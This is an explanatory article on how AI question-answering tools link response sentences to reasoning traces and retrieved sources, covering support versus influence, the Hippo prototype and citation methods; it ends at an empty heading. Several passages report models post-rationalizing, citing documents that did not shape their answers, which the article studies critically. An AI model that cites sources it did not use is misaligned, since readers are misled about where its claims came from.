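# Linking sentences of an AI answer to the reasoning and sources behind them

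## What the links show and the terms needed to judge them

Some AI question-answering tools highlight linked text when a reader points at a sentence in an answer. The linked text may come from a document the tool looked up or from reasoning the AI wrote out before it answered. Readers use these links to check whether an answer is true and to find out how the AI arrived at it, but a link that works well for one purpose may be useless for the other.

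### Language models, reasoning traces and retrieved passages

A language model is a computer program that writes text after training on a very large number of examples. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, based on all the tokens so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) writes the probability of token number i as p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), and the probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers can therefore compute the probability of any sentence in an answer and measure how it changes when they change the model's *context*, the text it was working from. What the model retains from training is stored separately in its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it,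 and nobody can identify a source by inspecting them.

Many current models write at length before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without the extra step immediately answers "a sugar cube". A reasoning model works through the riddle line by line, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and chooses coffee beans.

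The text a model writes before its answer is its *reasoning trace*. Papers and product pages also call it chain of thought, thinking or a draft, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* refers to "internal reasoning tokens". The *response* is the final answer meant for the user, usually written by the same model. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats the whole output as a trace enclosed between two markers, followed by the response, and uses single sentences as the units of the trace. Other researchers divide the trace into pieces by topic. A *reasoning node* is one such piece shown as a unit, often as a box in a tree diagram.

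In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches passages from a document collection or the web, and the system puts them into the model's context along with the question. Each fetched passage is a *source passage*. The model uses these passages to answer, and the system usually marks sentences in the response with the passages they supposedly came from. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call such a marker "a promise about provenance".

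In Google's research tool NotebookLM, hovering over a citation shows the quoted text, and selecting the citation opens the source at the quotation, according to Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*. Adobe's AI Assistant similarly opens the source file with the relevant content highlighted. The highlighting does not establish that the source supports the response, and Adobe's *Review citations and source content* sensibly tells readers to determine that for themselves. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied similar linking to reasoning traces in *Interactive Reasoning*. In their prototype, Hippo, hovering over a response sentence highlights nodes of the model's reasoning. In all three tools, a *link* is a displayed connection between a response sentence and a source passage or reasoning node.

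### An invented example: two heat pumps

Suppose a user asks which of two heat pumps is the better buy. The pumps, prices and texts below are all invented.

The system retrieves three source passages:

- **P1:** Heat pump A costs $8,000 and uses 3,000 kWh a year.
- **P2:** Heat pump B costs $10,000 and uses 2,000 kWh a year.
- **P3:** Electricity costs $0.30 per kWh.

The model writes a reasoning trace, which the interface cuts into four nodes:

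- **N1:** A costs $17,000 over ten years.
- **N2:** B costs $16,000 over ten years.
- **N3:** B is $1,000 cheaper.
- **N4:** Noise may matter to the user.

The response has three sentences:

- **S1:** B costs about $1,000 less over ten years.
- **S2:** B uses 1,000 kWh less a year.
- **S3:** Both pumps are quiet.

The sums are right. Ten years of electricity for A cost 10 × 3,000 × $0.30 = $9,000, and adding the purchase price makes $17,000. For B, the electricity costs $6,000 and the total is $16,000.

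Pointing at S1 might highlight N3, and pointing at S3 might highlight N4 because S3 and N4 are both about noise. The two links look the same on the screen, but only the first gives the reader any reason to believe the sentence.

### Match, support and influence

A reader can take a link to mean any of three things:

- **Match:** the two texts resemble each other, in wording or in topic.
- **Support:** the linked text, if true, makes the sentence true. Researchers also call this entailment.
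- **Influence:** changing or removing the linked text would change how likely the model is to write the sentence.

The link between S3 and N4 is a match without support. N4 raises the consideration that noise may matter to the user, which could be true even if both pumps were very loud. S3 makes a factual claim that appears in none of the passages or nodes. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives a similar case, in which a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that reads "Berlin has the best night-life". The document mentions Berlin but contains nothing about capitals.

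This can happen with a real model. Khan and Bhuyan gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, five passages and asked who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then pasted four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode and ran the model again. It gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the context. The pasted words, which do not form a complete statement, evidently changed which passage the model cited. They cannot explain the answer, because the model had already given it without them.

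It is just as easy to find passages that support a sentence without matching its wording. P1, P2 and P3 together make S1 true, but none of them contains the figure $1,000 or the words "ten years". A program that compared wording would find little overlap, and checking one passage at a time would also work badly because no single passage is enough to support S1. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three tests of corroboration that a program might apply here: whether the words occur verbatim in the source, whether they paraphrase it, and whether they follow logically from it. The verbatim test is a poor guide to support. In the paper's example, the response gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers", and a page about a railway of that length would pass the test without supporting the claim about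 the moon.

The definition of support includes the words "if true", so passages can support a sentence that is false. If the user's electricity actually costs $0.10 per kWh, P3 and S1 are both wrong for that user, but the passages still support S1 as written. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) uses the same condition in its annotation instructions. Annotators assume the selected sentences are true, then rate what follows for the claim on a scale from −1 (it would have to be false) to 1 (it would have to be fully true).

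Some of the worst cases fall between those ends. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes claims that exist in the source but have lost a critical qualifier, been reversed, or picked up tangential context that changes their meaning. Without "over ten years", S1 becomes "B costs about $1,000 less". A buyer would probably read that as the purchase price, but B costs $2,000 more to buy.

Influence is distinct from both of the others. A model may well have learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It can write the sentence from memory and then attach a document that agrees with it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The document supports the sentence but did not influence it. Wallat and colleagues therefore distinguish *citation correctness* (the cited passage supports the sentence) from *citation faithfulness* (the model used the passage to produce the sentence).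 Their formal definition of a faithful citation requires both, and also that the system retrieved the document.

In the reverse case, the model misreads a passage. If it mistook the 2,000 kWh in P2 for a monthly figure and wrote that B uses more electricity than A, P2 would have influenced that sentence without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this kind of error to argue for tracing influence in its own right. A search for supporting text may find nothing, while a search for influential text finds the passage that the model misread, which is much more useful for working out what went wrong.

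A passage can also influence a sentence it doesn't resemble. P3 doesn't mention heat pumps, and on its own it doesn't establish which one is cheaper. But if its price were $0.10, the ten-year costs would be $11,000 for A and $12,000 for B, which would reverse the conclusion. So if the model worked out S1 from the passages, P3 strongly influenced it. N4 may have influenced S3 as well, because a model that has just mentioned noise is presumably more likely to write about it again. The link from S3 to N4 would then be a fair clue to why the model wrote S3, but it wouldn't be a reason to believe S3.

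Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, found the same kind of mismatch between citations and influence in an actual system. They gave a small model ten documents and asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered yes and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. They then removed each document in turn and regenerated the answer. By their measure, removing one of the cited documents had only a weak effect, while seven uncited documents were influential. This is a single case, and the measure is crude. It scores changes in wording and citations, and the average score over the ten documents was 0.97 out of 1, so removing almost any document changed the output a lot. The cutoff between weak and influential also depended on the scores in that one example. Still, the case shows that a list of citations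 can match the benchmark exactly and leave out text that affected the output.

Worledge and colleagues call links of support *corroborative* and links of influence *contributive*. Their contributive links go back to training documents, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the word to text in the context. Worledge and colleagues also point out that corroboration does not depend on who or what wrote the sentence. If another model had produced S1, the same three passages would support it just as well, but influence would have to be measured again because it is specific to a particular model on a particular occasion.

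A careful reader can judge match and support by comparing the two texts, but cannot judge influence that way. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) notes that a model can produce identical text whether it took the information from a document or from memory, and concludes that researchers have to look inside the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues take a less drastic approach, changing the context and checking whether the sentence becomes less likely. Both methods require experiments that someone reading the answer cannot run.

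### Why a reasoning node is not like a source

Pang and colleagues point to RAG services such as Perplexity as a precedent for linking a response to the reasoning behind it. The precedent is a natural one, but imperfect. Someone else wrote the source passage before the model ran, and the reader can open it, see who published it and compare it with other sources. A reasoning node exists only because the model wrote it, just before writing the response.

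Suppose the model had misread the price of B as $9,000. It would then calculate a ten-year cost of $15,000 in N2, conclude in N3 that B is $2,000 cheaper, and repeat the $2,000 in S1. N3 would still fully support S1, because S1 would be true if N3 were. But both would be false, and the reader could find that out only by going back to P2. Support from a source is evidence for a sentence to the extent that the source is reliable. A reasoning node's support is useful but shows much less, only that the model's response agrees with its own working.

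A missing node is also weak evidence against a sentence. S2 is well founded because it follows from P1 and P2 by subtraction, but all the nodes about the pumps' costs are in dollars and none contains the yearly consumption. An interface that linked only to reasoning would have to leave S2 without a link or link it to a node that does not establish it.

Readers also use the two kinds of link for different purposes. They usually check a source to find out whether the sentence is true, and support largely answers that question. They more often look at a reasoning node to find out how the model reached the sentence, which is a question about influence. Pang and colleagues wanted their links to help explain how the response came about. A method that checks only for support can therefore work quite well for sources but fail to show what influenced the response.

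The reader may not be seeing the reasoning trace at all. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns the raw chain of thought of Claude models. Recent ones return no reasoning text by default, and a developer who asks for it gets a summary written by a different model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw text from gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and notes that the company's hosted models do not offer this for now. A summary may be accurate, and a sentence in it may match or support a sentence in the response. But according to Anthropic's page, the model doing the thinking never receives the summary, so the summary's wording cannot have influenced the response.

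## How the Hippo prototype links sentences to reasoning nodes

Pang and colleagues built Hippo to help people make decisions that involve uncertain trade-offs. According to Pang's *About Me* page, the paper appeared at a conference on intelligent user interfaces in Cyprus in March 2026. A user types a question, watches the reasoning appear as a tree of nodes, edits it, and then asks for the response. Most of the design supports the editing. The links between sentences and nodes are used only once there is a response to hover over.

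The links serve the last of the paper's five design goals, to "attribute the final output to specific parts of the reasoning chain". Pang and colleagues support this goal with earlier studies. Some found that the presence of sources affects how credible people find an AI tool's output, and others suggested that links give people a stronger sense of control over generated text and ownership of it. They also cite Perplexity and similar services as precedent. These are reasons to expect that links will affect users, but they would apply equally to links that point to the wrong place.

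### From the question to an editable tree

Hippo uses DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download, to generate the reasoning trace. Hippo needs a model like this because it has to access the raw trace and later send an altered version back to the model. It could not work the same way with a hosted model that returns only a summary of its reasoning.

GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, does the rest of the processing. Pang and colleagues chose it for its speed and low price. Hippo first strips the line breaks from the trace, then sends it to GPT-4o with written instructions, called a prompt, to divide the text into fewer than eight paragraphs, each about one high-level idea. DeepSeek-R1 often spends several paragraphs on a single topic, and without this step the trees were sparse and shallow.

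Each group then goes to a second prompt, which the paper calls the Structure operator. The prompt includes a worked example and tells GPT-4o to insert XML-style tags, which mark where a stretch of text begins and ends. A "topic" tag encloses a major new area of thought. A "branch" tag encloses a subtopic, and branches can sit inside other branches. In the paper's example, about where to go for spring break, beach destinations form one branch and cities with cultural attractions another. Each tagged stretch becomes a node. In the heat pump example from the previous section, GPT-4o might put N1, N2 and N3 (the ten-year costs and the difference between them) under a topic about cost, and N4 (noise may matter to the user) under its own topic.

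A third prompt, the Clarify operator, marks passages where the user could add something useful, such as a preference or a personal experience. Hippo pauses at these nodes and shows the user a question. It would likely pause at N4, for example, and the user might reply that the pump will stand under a bedroom window. An early version paused at every node, which demanded too much attention. Users also grew frustrated with near-identical questions from different branches, so Hippo now compares each new question with earlier ones and drops close duplicates.

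When the user has finished editing, Hippo places the edited reasoning after the original question, between the markers that DeepSeek-R1 normally puts around its own thinking, and the model writes a response. The edited reasoning can influence the response because it is in the model's context, and it may contain sentences that DeepSeek-R1 never wrote. A user could roughly test a node's influence by deleting it and seeing whether the response changes, but Hippo does not use such comparisons to make its links.

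### What the cutting can change

Every link in Hippo ends at a node, so how GPT-4o divides the trace into nodes determines what a link can point to. *TRACES* (2026) finds no consensus on what counts as a reasoning step and describes four main ways to divide a trace: by token or sentence, by paragraph, at special markers or changes in the model's uncertainty, and by asking a model to do it.

Ordinary paragraphs work fairly well as units of reasoning. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) sorted pieces of reasoning traces by the kind of mental process they expressed, and 82.2% of paragraphs contained exactly one kind. In a sample of 100 traces, cutting by sentence instead of paragraph raised the share of single-process pieces from 73.2% to 89.0%, but it also raised the average number of pieces per trace from about 112 to 182. A tree of 182 nodes would be hard to read. Hippo instead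 groups paragraphs into topics before subdividing them, which suits a reader who wants an overview but makes links less precise. If GPT-4o left N1, N2 and N3 in a single node, a link from S1 (B costs about $1,000 less over ten years) would cover the whole calculation, and the reader would have to find the relevant line in it.

A more serious worry is that a language model may change the trace while marking the steps. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) raise this in *Reasoning Jury* and add that the model places the boundaries differently from one run to the next. They instead use a fixed rule that starts a new step at a blank line only if the text before it ends a sentence. The more common rule of cutting at every blank line can split a piece of code or an algebraic derivation in the middle.

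In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) ran into the rewriting problem while building a dataset that includes traces from DeepSeek-R1. When they asked language models to split a whole trace, the pieces often did not match the original, and some were more than 10,000 characters long. They now divide the trace by rule, have a model subdivide the chunks, and use an alignment algorithm to map any pieces that do not match back onto the original text. The model's cuts still sometimes differed from human ones, nearly always because one split a sentence that the other left whole. The model split more finely in 64.2% of those cases. Lee and colleagues judged that this made little difference to the overall structure, so the exact position of the cuts seems to matter less than preserving the original wording.

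Hippo's prompts tell GPT-4o to keep the exact text when it groups the trace and only to tag it afterwards. Working on one group at a time probably helps too. But Pang and colleagues describe no check that GPT-4o followed these instructions. The prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) requires that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the original trace character for character, which a few lines of code can verify. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second model by prompting the reasoning model to write in separate steps that a program can turn into nodes.

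A small tagging error could mislead the user. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 had written "B is $1,000 cheaper if electricity stays at $0.30", and GPT-4o had dropped the condition while tagging. The user would see only "B is $1,000 cheaper" in N3, and nothing on the screen would show that the original sentence had a condition. If Hippo then built the edited trace from the nodes, DeepSeek-R1 would also receive the claim without its condition.

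A topic tree omits relations between steps even when it keeps every word. N3 follows from N1 and N2 by subtraction, but the tree only places all three under "cost". Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, point out that a tree cannot represent a step that depends on several earlier ones, two lines of thought that merge, or a result that the model reuses later. These structures are common. Lee and colleagues recorded the relations between steps in their dataset and calculated that a nested tree, which does not allow relations to cross, would lose about 42.6% of them.

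How much this matters depends on the purpose. Banfi and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a trace's final answer was correct from the trace's shape alone. With their richer graphs, it was right at most 2.5 percentage points more often than an earlier method based on trees, so using a tree loses little accuracy for that task. But someone checking where the $1,000 in S1 came from needs the relations that the tree leaves out. Some Hippo users said that reasoning is more like a network than a hierarchy, and Pang and colleagues suggest that future versions show it that way.

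### The Link operator

Once DeepSeek-R1 has written the response, the Link operator connects it to the tree. Pang and colleagues treated this as natural language inference, a standard task in which a program decides whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or neither. The reasoning node is the premise and the piece of the response is the hypothesis, so this is a test of support in the previous section's terms.

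Pang and colleagues first built the operator with bart-large, a language model much smaller and older than GPT-4o. Classifiers of this kind normally judge one pair of texts at a time, so a tree with 40 nodes and a response with 15 paragraphs would require 600 judgments. Processing a batch frequently took more than a minute, far too slow for highlighting that should appear when the user moves a mouse. They therefore switched to GPT-4o with a *zero-shot* prompt, which contains instructions but no worked examples. They cite other research in which large models did well at this task without special training, but they do not report comparing the two versions on Hippo's own links.

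The prompt gives GPT-4o numbered lists of all the nodes and of the response paragraphs. For each paragraph, GPT-4o must name the node that "most strongly entails or supports it" and score the strength of the entailment between 0 and 1.

The prompt has no option for "none of these", so GPT-4o has to name a node for every paragraph. It names only one, even where the paragraph depends on several. Hippo might have used the strength score to hide weak links, but the paper mentions no cutoff. The interface highlights links for single sentences, but the published prompt works on paragraphs, so sentences in the same paragraph presumably share a node, regardless of their content.

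Repetition also makes linking harder. In the traces that Banfi and colleagues studied, 10.8% of the nodes belonged to groups with the same content. When a model calculates a figure, uses it and later restates it, all three nodes may support the same sentence about equally well. GPT-4o has to pick one, and a link to the restatement would be much less useful to the reader than a link to the calculation.

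The heat pump example shows how these rules might play out, if each sentence of the response is a paragraph of its own:

- **S1, "B costs about $1,000 less over ten years":** GPT-4o would very likely choose N3, "B is $1,000 cheaper". That is a good link, but N1 and N2 stay dark although N3 was calculated from them. If N2 contained an error, the highlight would not lead the reader to it.
- **S2, "B uses 1,000 kWh less a year":** No node gives the yearly consumption, but GPT-4o has to choose one anyway. N3 is a tempting choice, because it also compares B with A and also contains the number 1,000.
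- **S3, "Both pumps are quiet":** GPT-4o would probably choose N4, the only node about noise.

The link from S2 to N3 is false, but a hurried reader could easily accept it. N3 is about dollars over ten years, while S2 is about kilowatt-hours in one year. A pump can be cheaper overall because of its purchase price and still use more electricity. Because S2 is true, checking it elsewhere wouldn't reveal the bad link. S3 is more dangerous because the highlight makes an unsupported sentence more convincing.

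A newer model would probably score these links more sensibly than GPT-4o, but it would still have to name a node for S2 and S3 unless someone changed the prompt.

Better choices would not make the links evidence of influence either, because GPT-4o makes them and a different model, DeepSeek-R1, did the reasoning. GPT-4o receives two finished texts and has no access to the probabilities that DeepSeek-R1 assigned to its words or to anything else that happened inside that model.

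Pang and colleagues describe the links in three different ways. They introduce the operator as a way to trace how reasoning steps influence particular conclusions. In the prompt, they ask about entailment, which is support. In the limitations section, they say the operator matches texts by "semantic similarity" and that the link "does not indicate a causal relationship internal to the model". The last description is the most reliable, at least about causes, because nothing in the method could detect an influence. They leave a causal method to future work. The caveat about causation appears near the end of the paper, however, and a person using the interface sees only a highlighted node.

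### What the user study measured

Pang and colleagues tested Hippo with 16 people aged 19 to 40 who all used AI chatbots more than once a week. Eleven of them rarely or never read the reasoning that such tools display. Each participant used both Hippo and a comparison system (a within-subjects design), which showed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as plain running text. Participants could edit the reasoning in both systems, which was fair because allowing edits only in Hippo would have guaranteed it an advantage in user control.

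Participants worked on two everyday dilemmas. In one, cognitive decline is hurting their parents' finances, but the parents are fiercely independent and get upset at offers of help. In the other, a close friend who often stays over has been eating their food and using their things without asking. Pang and colleagues varied the order of the dilemmas and of the systems. Participants rated nine statements on a seven-point scale after using each system, and were interviewed for about 15 minutes at the end.

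The table gives the average ratings. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two systems were equally good on that question. Pang and colleagues count values below 0.05 as significant.

| Statement rated | Plain text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
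| Layout makes the logic easy to understand | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in one's potential decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Would use in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

Hippo scored higher on all nine questions, and the largest gain was for layout. With nine questions, one or two low p-values can occur by chance, and the paper reports no correction for this. The evidence is strongest for control and sense-making, the only results that would pass the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by nine to give about 0.0056. The result for confidence barely passes the uncorrected threshold.

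Hippo may still have made a difference in the four results that did not reach significance. Pang and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention, and a study of this size can easily miss a smaller effect. The average for caution also combines opposite changes, as seven participants became more cautious with Hippo, seven became less cautious and two did not change. One of those who became less cautious explained that, after working with the reasoning, they trusted the response to reflect their feedback.

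In interviews, participants said they liked being able to select and delete whole nodes and found the tree easier to follow than continuous text, which may help explain the gains. One said they knew they could edit the plain version but did not know where to start. Pang and colleagues think the pauses for feedback account for some of the gains in control and awareness. Everyone answered the feedback questions, but participants rarely edited a node without being asked. One took the repeated questions as a sign that the model was not very good.

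These results don't show whether the links helped. Hippo differed from the plain version in its tree, pauses, tools for changing nodes and links all at once, and none of the nine statements mentions the links. The participants' comments quoted in the paper are about the tree, the editing and the personalized responses, not the highlighting. Two participants later tried Hippo on their own work, a neuroscientist with a question about memory and a financial analyst with a possible company acquisition, and they too talked about exploring and extending the reasoning. To isolate the effect of the links, Pang and colleagues would have needed to compare Hippo with a version without highlighting or, better, one whose highlights pointed to the wrong nodes. If users rated the version with wrong links just as highly, their ratings would be weak evidence of the links' quality.

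The study also did not measure how accurate the links were. That would have required people to judge, for a sample of linked pairs, whether the node supported the sentence, and the sample would have needed some sentences that no node supported. The dilemmas also made errors hard to notice. Participants could not look up whether to confront a friend, and a node about friendship will seem relevant to almost any sentence about friendship. So the ratings do not show whether the extra point of confidence that users reported with Hippo was deserved.

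## Other ways of producing the links

Hippo's Link operator compares two finished texts. Many systems that cite sources do the same, while others have the model write citations into the response as it generates it. A newer approach logs each step of an analysis as a program runs it, and the response then points to entries in the log.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | How it usually fails |
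|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc matching | A finished response and a set of passages or nodes | Pairs of texts, each with a score or verdict | It links texts that only share a topic, and misses support spread over several passages |
| Citing while writing | A question and labeled passages in the model's context | A response with citation markers in it | The marker points to a real passage that does not support the sentence, or is missing |
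| Recording provenance | A question, data, and tools that log what they do | A response whose claims point to log entries | The log is accurate, but the model ran the wrong analysis or cited the wrong entry |

### Matching texts after the fact

Matching texts by their embeddings takes the least computation. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar content get similar vectors. A program calculates the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It links the two texts if the similarity is above a chosen threshold.

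For 15 sentences and 40 source passages, the embedding model runs 55 times, once per text, and comparing the resulting lists of numbers is quick arithmetic. An entailment classifier has to run once for each of the 600 pairs, which made Hippo's first version too slow. A prompted judge is a language model instructed to decide which texts support which. It can judge all the pairs in one call, as in Hippo, or judge each pair separately at a much higher price.

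Embeddings are good at finding texts on the same topic, but a false sentence is often on the same topic as the passage that refutes it. In the heat pump example, "B costs about $1,000 more over ten years" differs from S1 by one word. It would probably get the same link to N3 ("B is $1,000 cheaper"), although N3 contradicts it. Negation causes a similar problem. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tests for it by checking whether a sentence's embedding is closer to the embedding of a paraphrase or of a plain negation. It also cites earlier research in which BERT, a widely used text model, was insensitive to negation.

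*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) measured how much this matters for detecting unsupported responses, which is roughly the same decision as refusing to place a link. Sinha set each detector's threshold to catch about 95% of the unsupported responses, then counted how many supported responses it flagged by mistake. A detector that combined embeddings, entailment and word overlap raised no false alarms when the errors were made artificially by swapping answers between questions. On HaluEval, a collection of subtler errors by ChatGPT, it flagged every supported response. Its false alarm rate was 88% on a benchmark with errors from six models, and 50% on biographies by the older GPT-3.

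Moving the threshold doesn't help because sound and unsupported responses have similar average scores on HaluEval. They averaged 0.30 and 0.33, where a higher score means a worse fit with the source. On the artificial errors, the averages were 0.11 and 0.49. Sinha read 30 of the HaluEval examples and classed 87% of the errors as subtle rewordings or plausible inferences, such as overgeneralizing a statement. A reader could easily miss these errors too.

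Sinha also tested an entailment classifier, which should do better because it tests for support and not just similarity. It used a version of bart-large, the model that Pang and colleagues tried first in Hippo, and it also flagged every sound HaluEval response. But combining two entailment classifiers lowered the rate to 57%, so Sinha's conclusion that all such methods fail for the same reason seems too strong. Catching 95% of errors is also a demanding target. OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, prompted to act as a judge, caught just 67% of the unsupported responses, though it flagged only 7% of the sound ones. Sinha estimates that embeddings set to catch the same 67% would flag about 78% of the sound responses. A current model would probably catch more errors than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024.

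A sentence that needs several passages, as S1 does, would do badly on Sinha's entailment score, which gives each sentence the best result that any single document achieves. A program could test combinations, but ten passages already make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A judge that reads all the passages at once avoids this work if its instructions allow it to name more than one passage, but Hippo's instructions do not.

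Searching for evidence only when a reader asks can save money. In *LAQuer* (2025), the reader selects a phrase in the response and the system finds the evidence for it, which gives much shorter citations than linking whole sentences. The method still needs many language model calls, and it has difficulty with facts that depend on the surrounding text. If a reader selected "1,000 kWh less a year" in S2, the system would have to work out that the phrase compares B with A before it could look for support.

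A matching step that runs after the answer is written can change the list of sources but not the answer. *MegaMem* (2026), a retrieval system for very large document collections, reports source lists averaging 2.31 documents with this step and 5.00 without it, with equally good answers. The shorter lists are easier to check. *MegaMem* describes the removed documents as "unsupported or unused", but the step only looks for documents that directly support the answer. It could therefore remove a document that the model misread, or that helped it choose between two others, even though that document influenced the answer.

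Matching can also replace a good link with a bad one. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from a video about an electrical circuit. The model had correctly cited the moment at 3:45 when an oscilloscope shows a current of 2 amperes. A later matching pass spread the citations over earlier moments, including one ten seconds into the video. On another set of videos, the same kind of pass helped by finding evidence for scene details that the model had left uncited.

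A link can be more informative if it also shows contradiction, because a link based only on similarity would highlight a contradicting passage in the same way as a supporting one. *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) describes a decision-support system in which a language model writes out its assumptions, points of view, inferences and expected consequences, one group at a time. For each of these, the system retrieves passages from a report the user supplied and classifies them as strong support, weak support, neutral, weak contradiction or strong contradiction. Clicking on a passage opens the report at that point.

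Criticality does this matching before the reasoning is complete. If the evidence contradicts an item or gives it too little support, the system switches the item off by default. The model builds the next group only from items that are on, so a wrong classification could change the conclusion as well as mislead the reader. The user can override the default. In the paper's scenario, the system switches off an assumption about how quickly people acquire technical skills in a report on the future of jobs. A student reading the report switches it back on because he wants the assumption to reflect his own situation, which the report cannot settle.

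Chang and colleagues compared Criticality with ChatGPT 5 Pro in a study of 13 people. Raters who did not know which system each person had used gave higher marks to the written justifications from Criticality. The two systems differed in many ways, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of the evidence links in particular.

### Citing while writing

A model can also place the citations itself. The developer labels each passage, puts the passages into the context and tells the model to write the matching label after each claim. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* explains how to do this with the company's models. It suggests generally citing blocks of text, since whole documents are imprecise and line numbers are harder for the model to get right. It also recommends markers similar to those in the models' training, because unfamiliar formats cause more mistakes, especially on complex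 tasks or when the developer has limited how much the model reasons.

The sample instructions tell the model to cite only sources that directly support the text and never to invent a label, but a model can fail to follow them. OpenAI leaves it to developers to check the result. The sample code on the page checks only that a label has the right form, so it would accept a citation of "file9" even if the context held only three files. Developers could easily compare each label with the list of real ones, but this would confirm only that the source exists.

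Some commercial services do this check for the developer. Anthropic's page *Citations* describes a service that splits plain text and PDF documents into sentences, which Anthropic's model Claude cites in a standard format. A program converts each citation into a location in the document and copies the words there, so Claude cannot misquote them. In May 2026 Anthropic stated on this page that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". In its sample notebook, Anthropic also states that citations cannot point to places that the developer did not supply.

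By November 2026, Anthropic was describing the feature as returning "the exact passages that support each claim". The copying step ensures that the passages are exact, but they support the claim only if Claude chooses them well. If Claude wrote that B uses more electricity than A and cited P2, the pointer would be valid but the sentence would be false. Anthropic also warns on the November page that the service does not guarantee a citation for every value a developer asks for, and that a request for only structured data may produce few or no citations. A sentence without a link may therefore be well supported.

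Claude can also use text that it cannot cite. Developers can attach a title and background notes to a document, and Claude receives both but can cite only the document's main text. If a developer put the electricity price from P3 into the notes, the price could influence S1 as much as before, but the answer could not link to it.

Other providers return similar information in different forms. Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* describes a list that connects each segment of a response to one or more retrieved chunks of text, which suits a sentence like S1. For Gemini 2.0 and earlier models, each connection also had a score from 0 to 1 for Google's confidence that the source supported the claim. For Gemini 2.5 and later, the list of scores is empty, so developers can no longer use scores to hide doubtful links. Cohere's *RAG Citations* gives an example in which the links attach to phrases within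 a sentence, such as "Emperor penguins". Cohere also lets developers who display a response as the model writes it choose between fast and accurate citations.

Researchers have also trained models to cite. *C²-Cite* (2026) does this to make the model less dependent on following a prompt's formatting rules, while still producing the response and citations in one pass. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models to indicate when they are relying on memory (*Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*). These models can cite either an exact extract from a retrieved document or a statement of their internal knowledge, to which they must attach a confidence score.

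In one example from Shen and colleagues, the model has to name the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. It cites a retrieved document that places the signing in Maastricht, in the Netherlands. It then adds from memory that the capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam, with a confidence of 0.8, and cites both statements for its answer. To teach the model suitable scores, Shen and colleagues had it write several short documents from memory for each training question. The target score was the share of these documents that contained the right answer, so eight out of ten gave a target of 0.8. Marking a fact as remembered is more candid than attaching a convenient document to it. But like a reasoning node, the remembered statement is not independent evidence, because the model wrote it.

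In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025), Saxena, Padia and colleagues compared citing while writing with adding citations afterwards, using a small open model for nearly all the methods. On ALCE, a set of open-ended questions, the more elaborate method that added citations afterwards found 75% of the expected citations, against 37% for its counterpart that cited while writing. On FEVER, where the task is to verify single claims, citing while writing scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%) but found fewer of the expected citations (27% against 74%). Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses, and citing while writing where precision matters most.

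The FEVER figures are hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define correctness as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of citations that are right) and recall (the share of expected citations found), and they define coverage in almost the same words as recall. A system with 27% recall could not score above about 43% for correctness, so they must have counted coverage and recall differently. The methods also differed in more than timing, because one of those that add citations afterwards searches for new evidence once the draft exists. That search may well find better support, but a document the model had not received when it wrote a sentence cannot have influenced that sentence.

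### Attaching evidence to the reasoning

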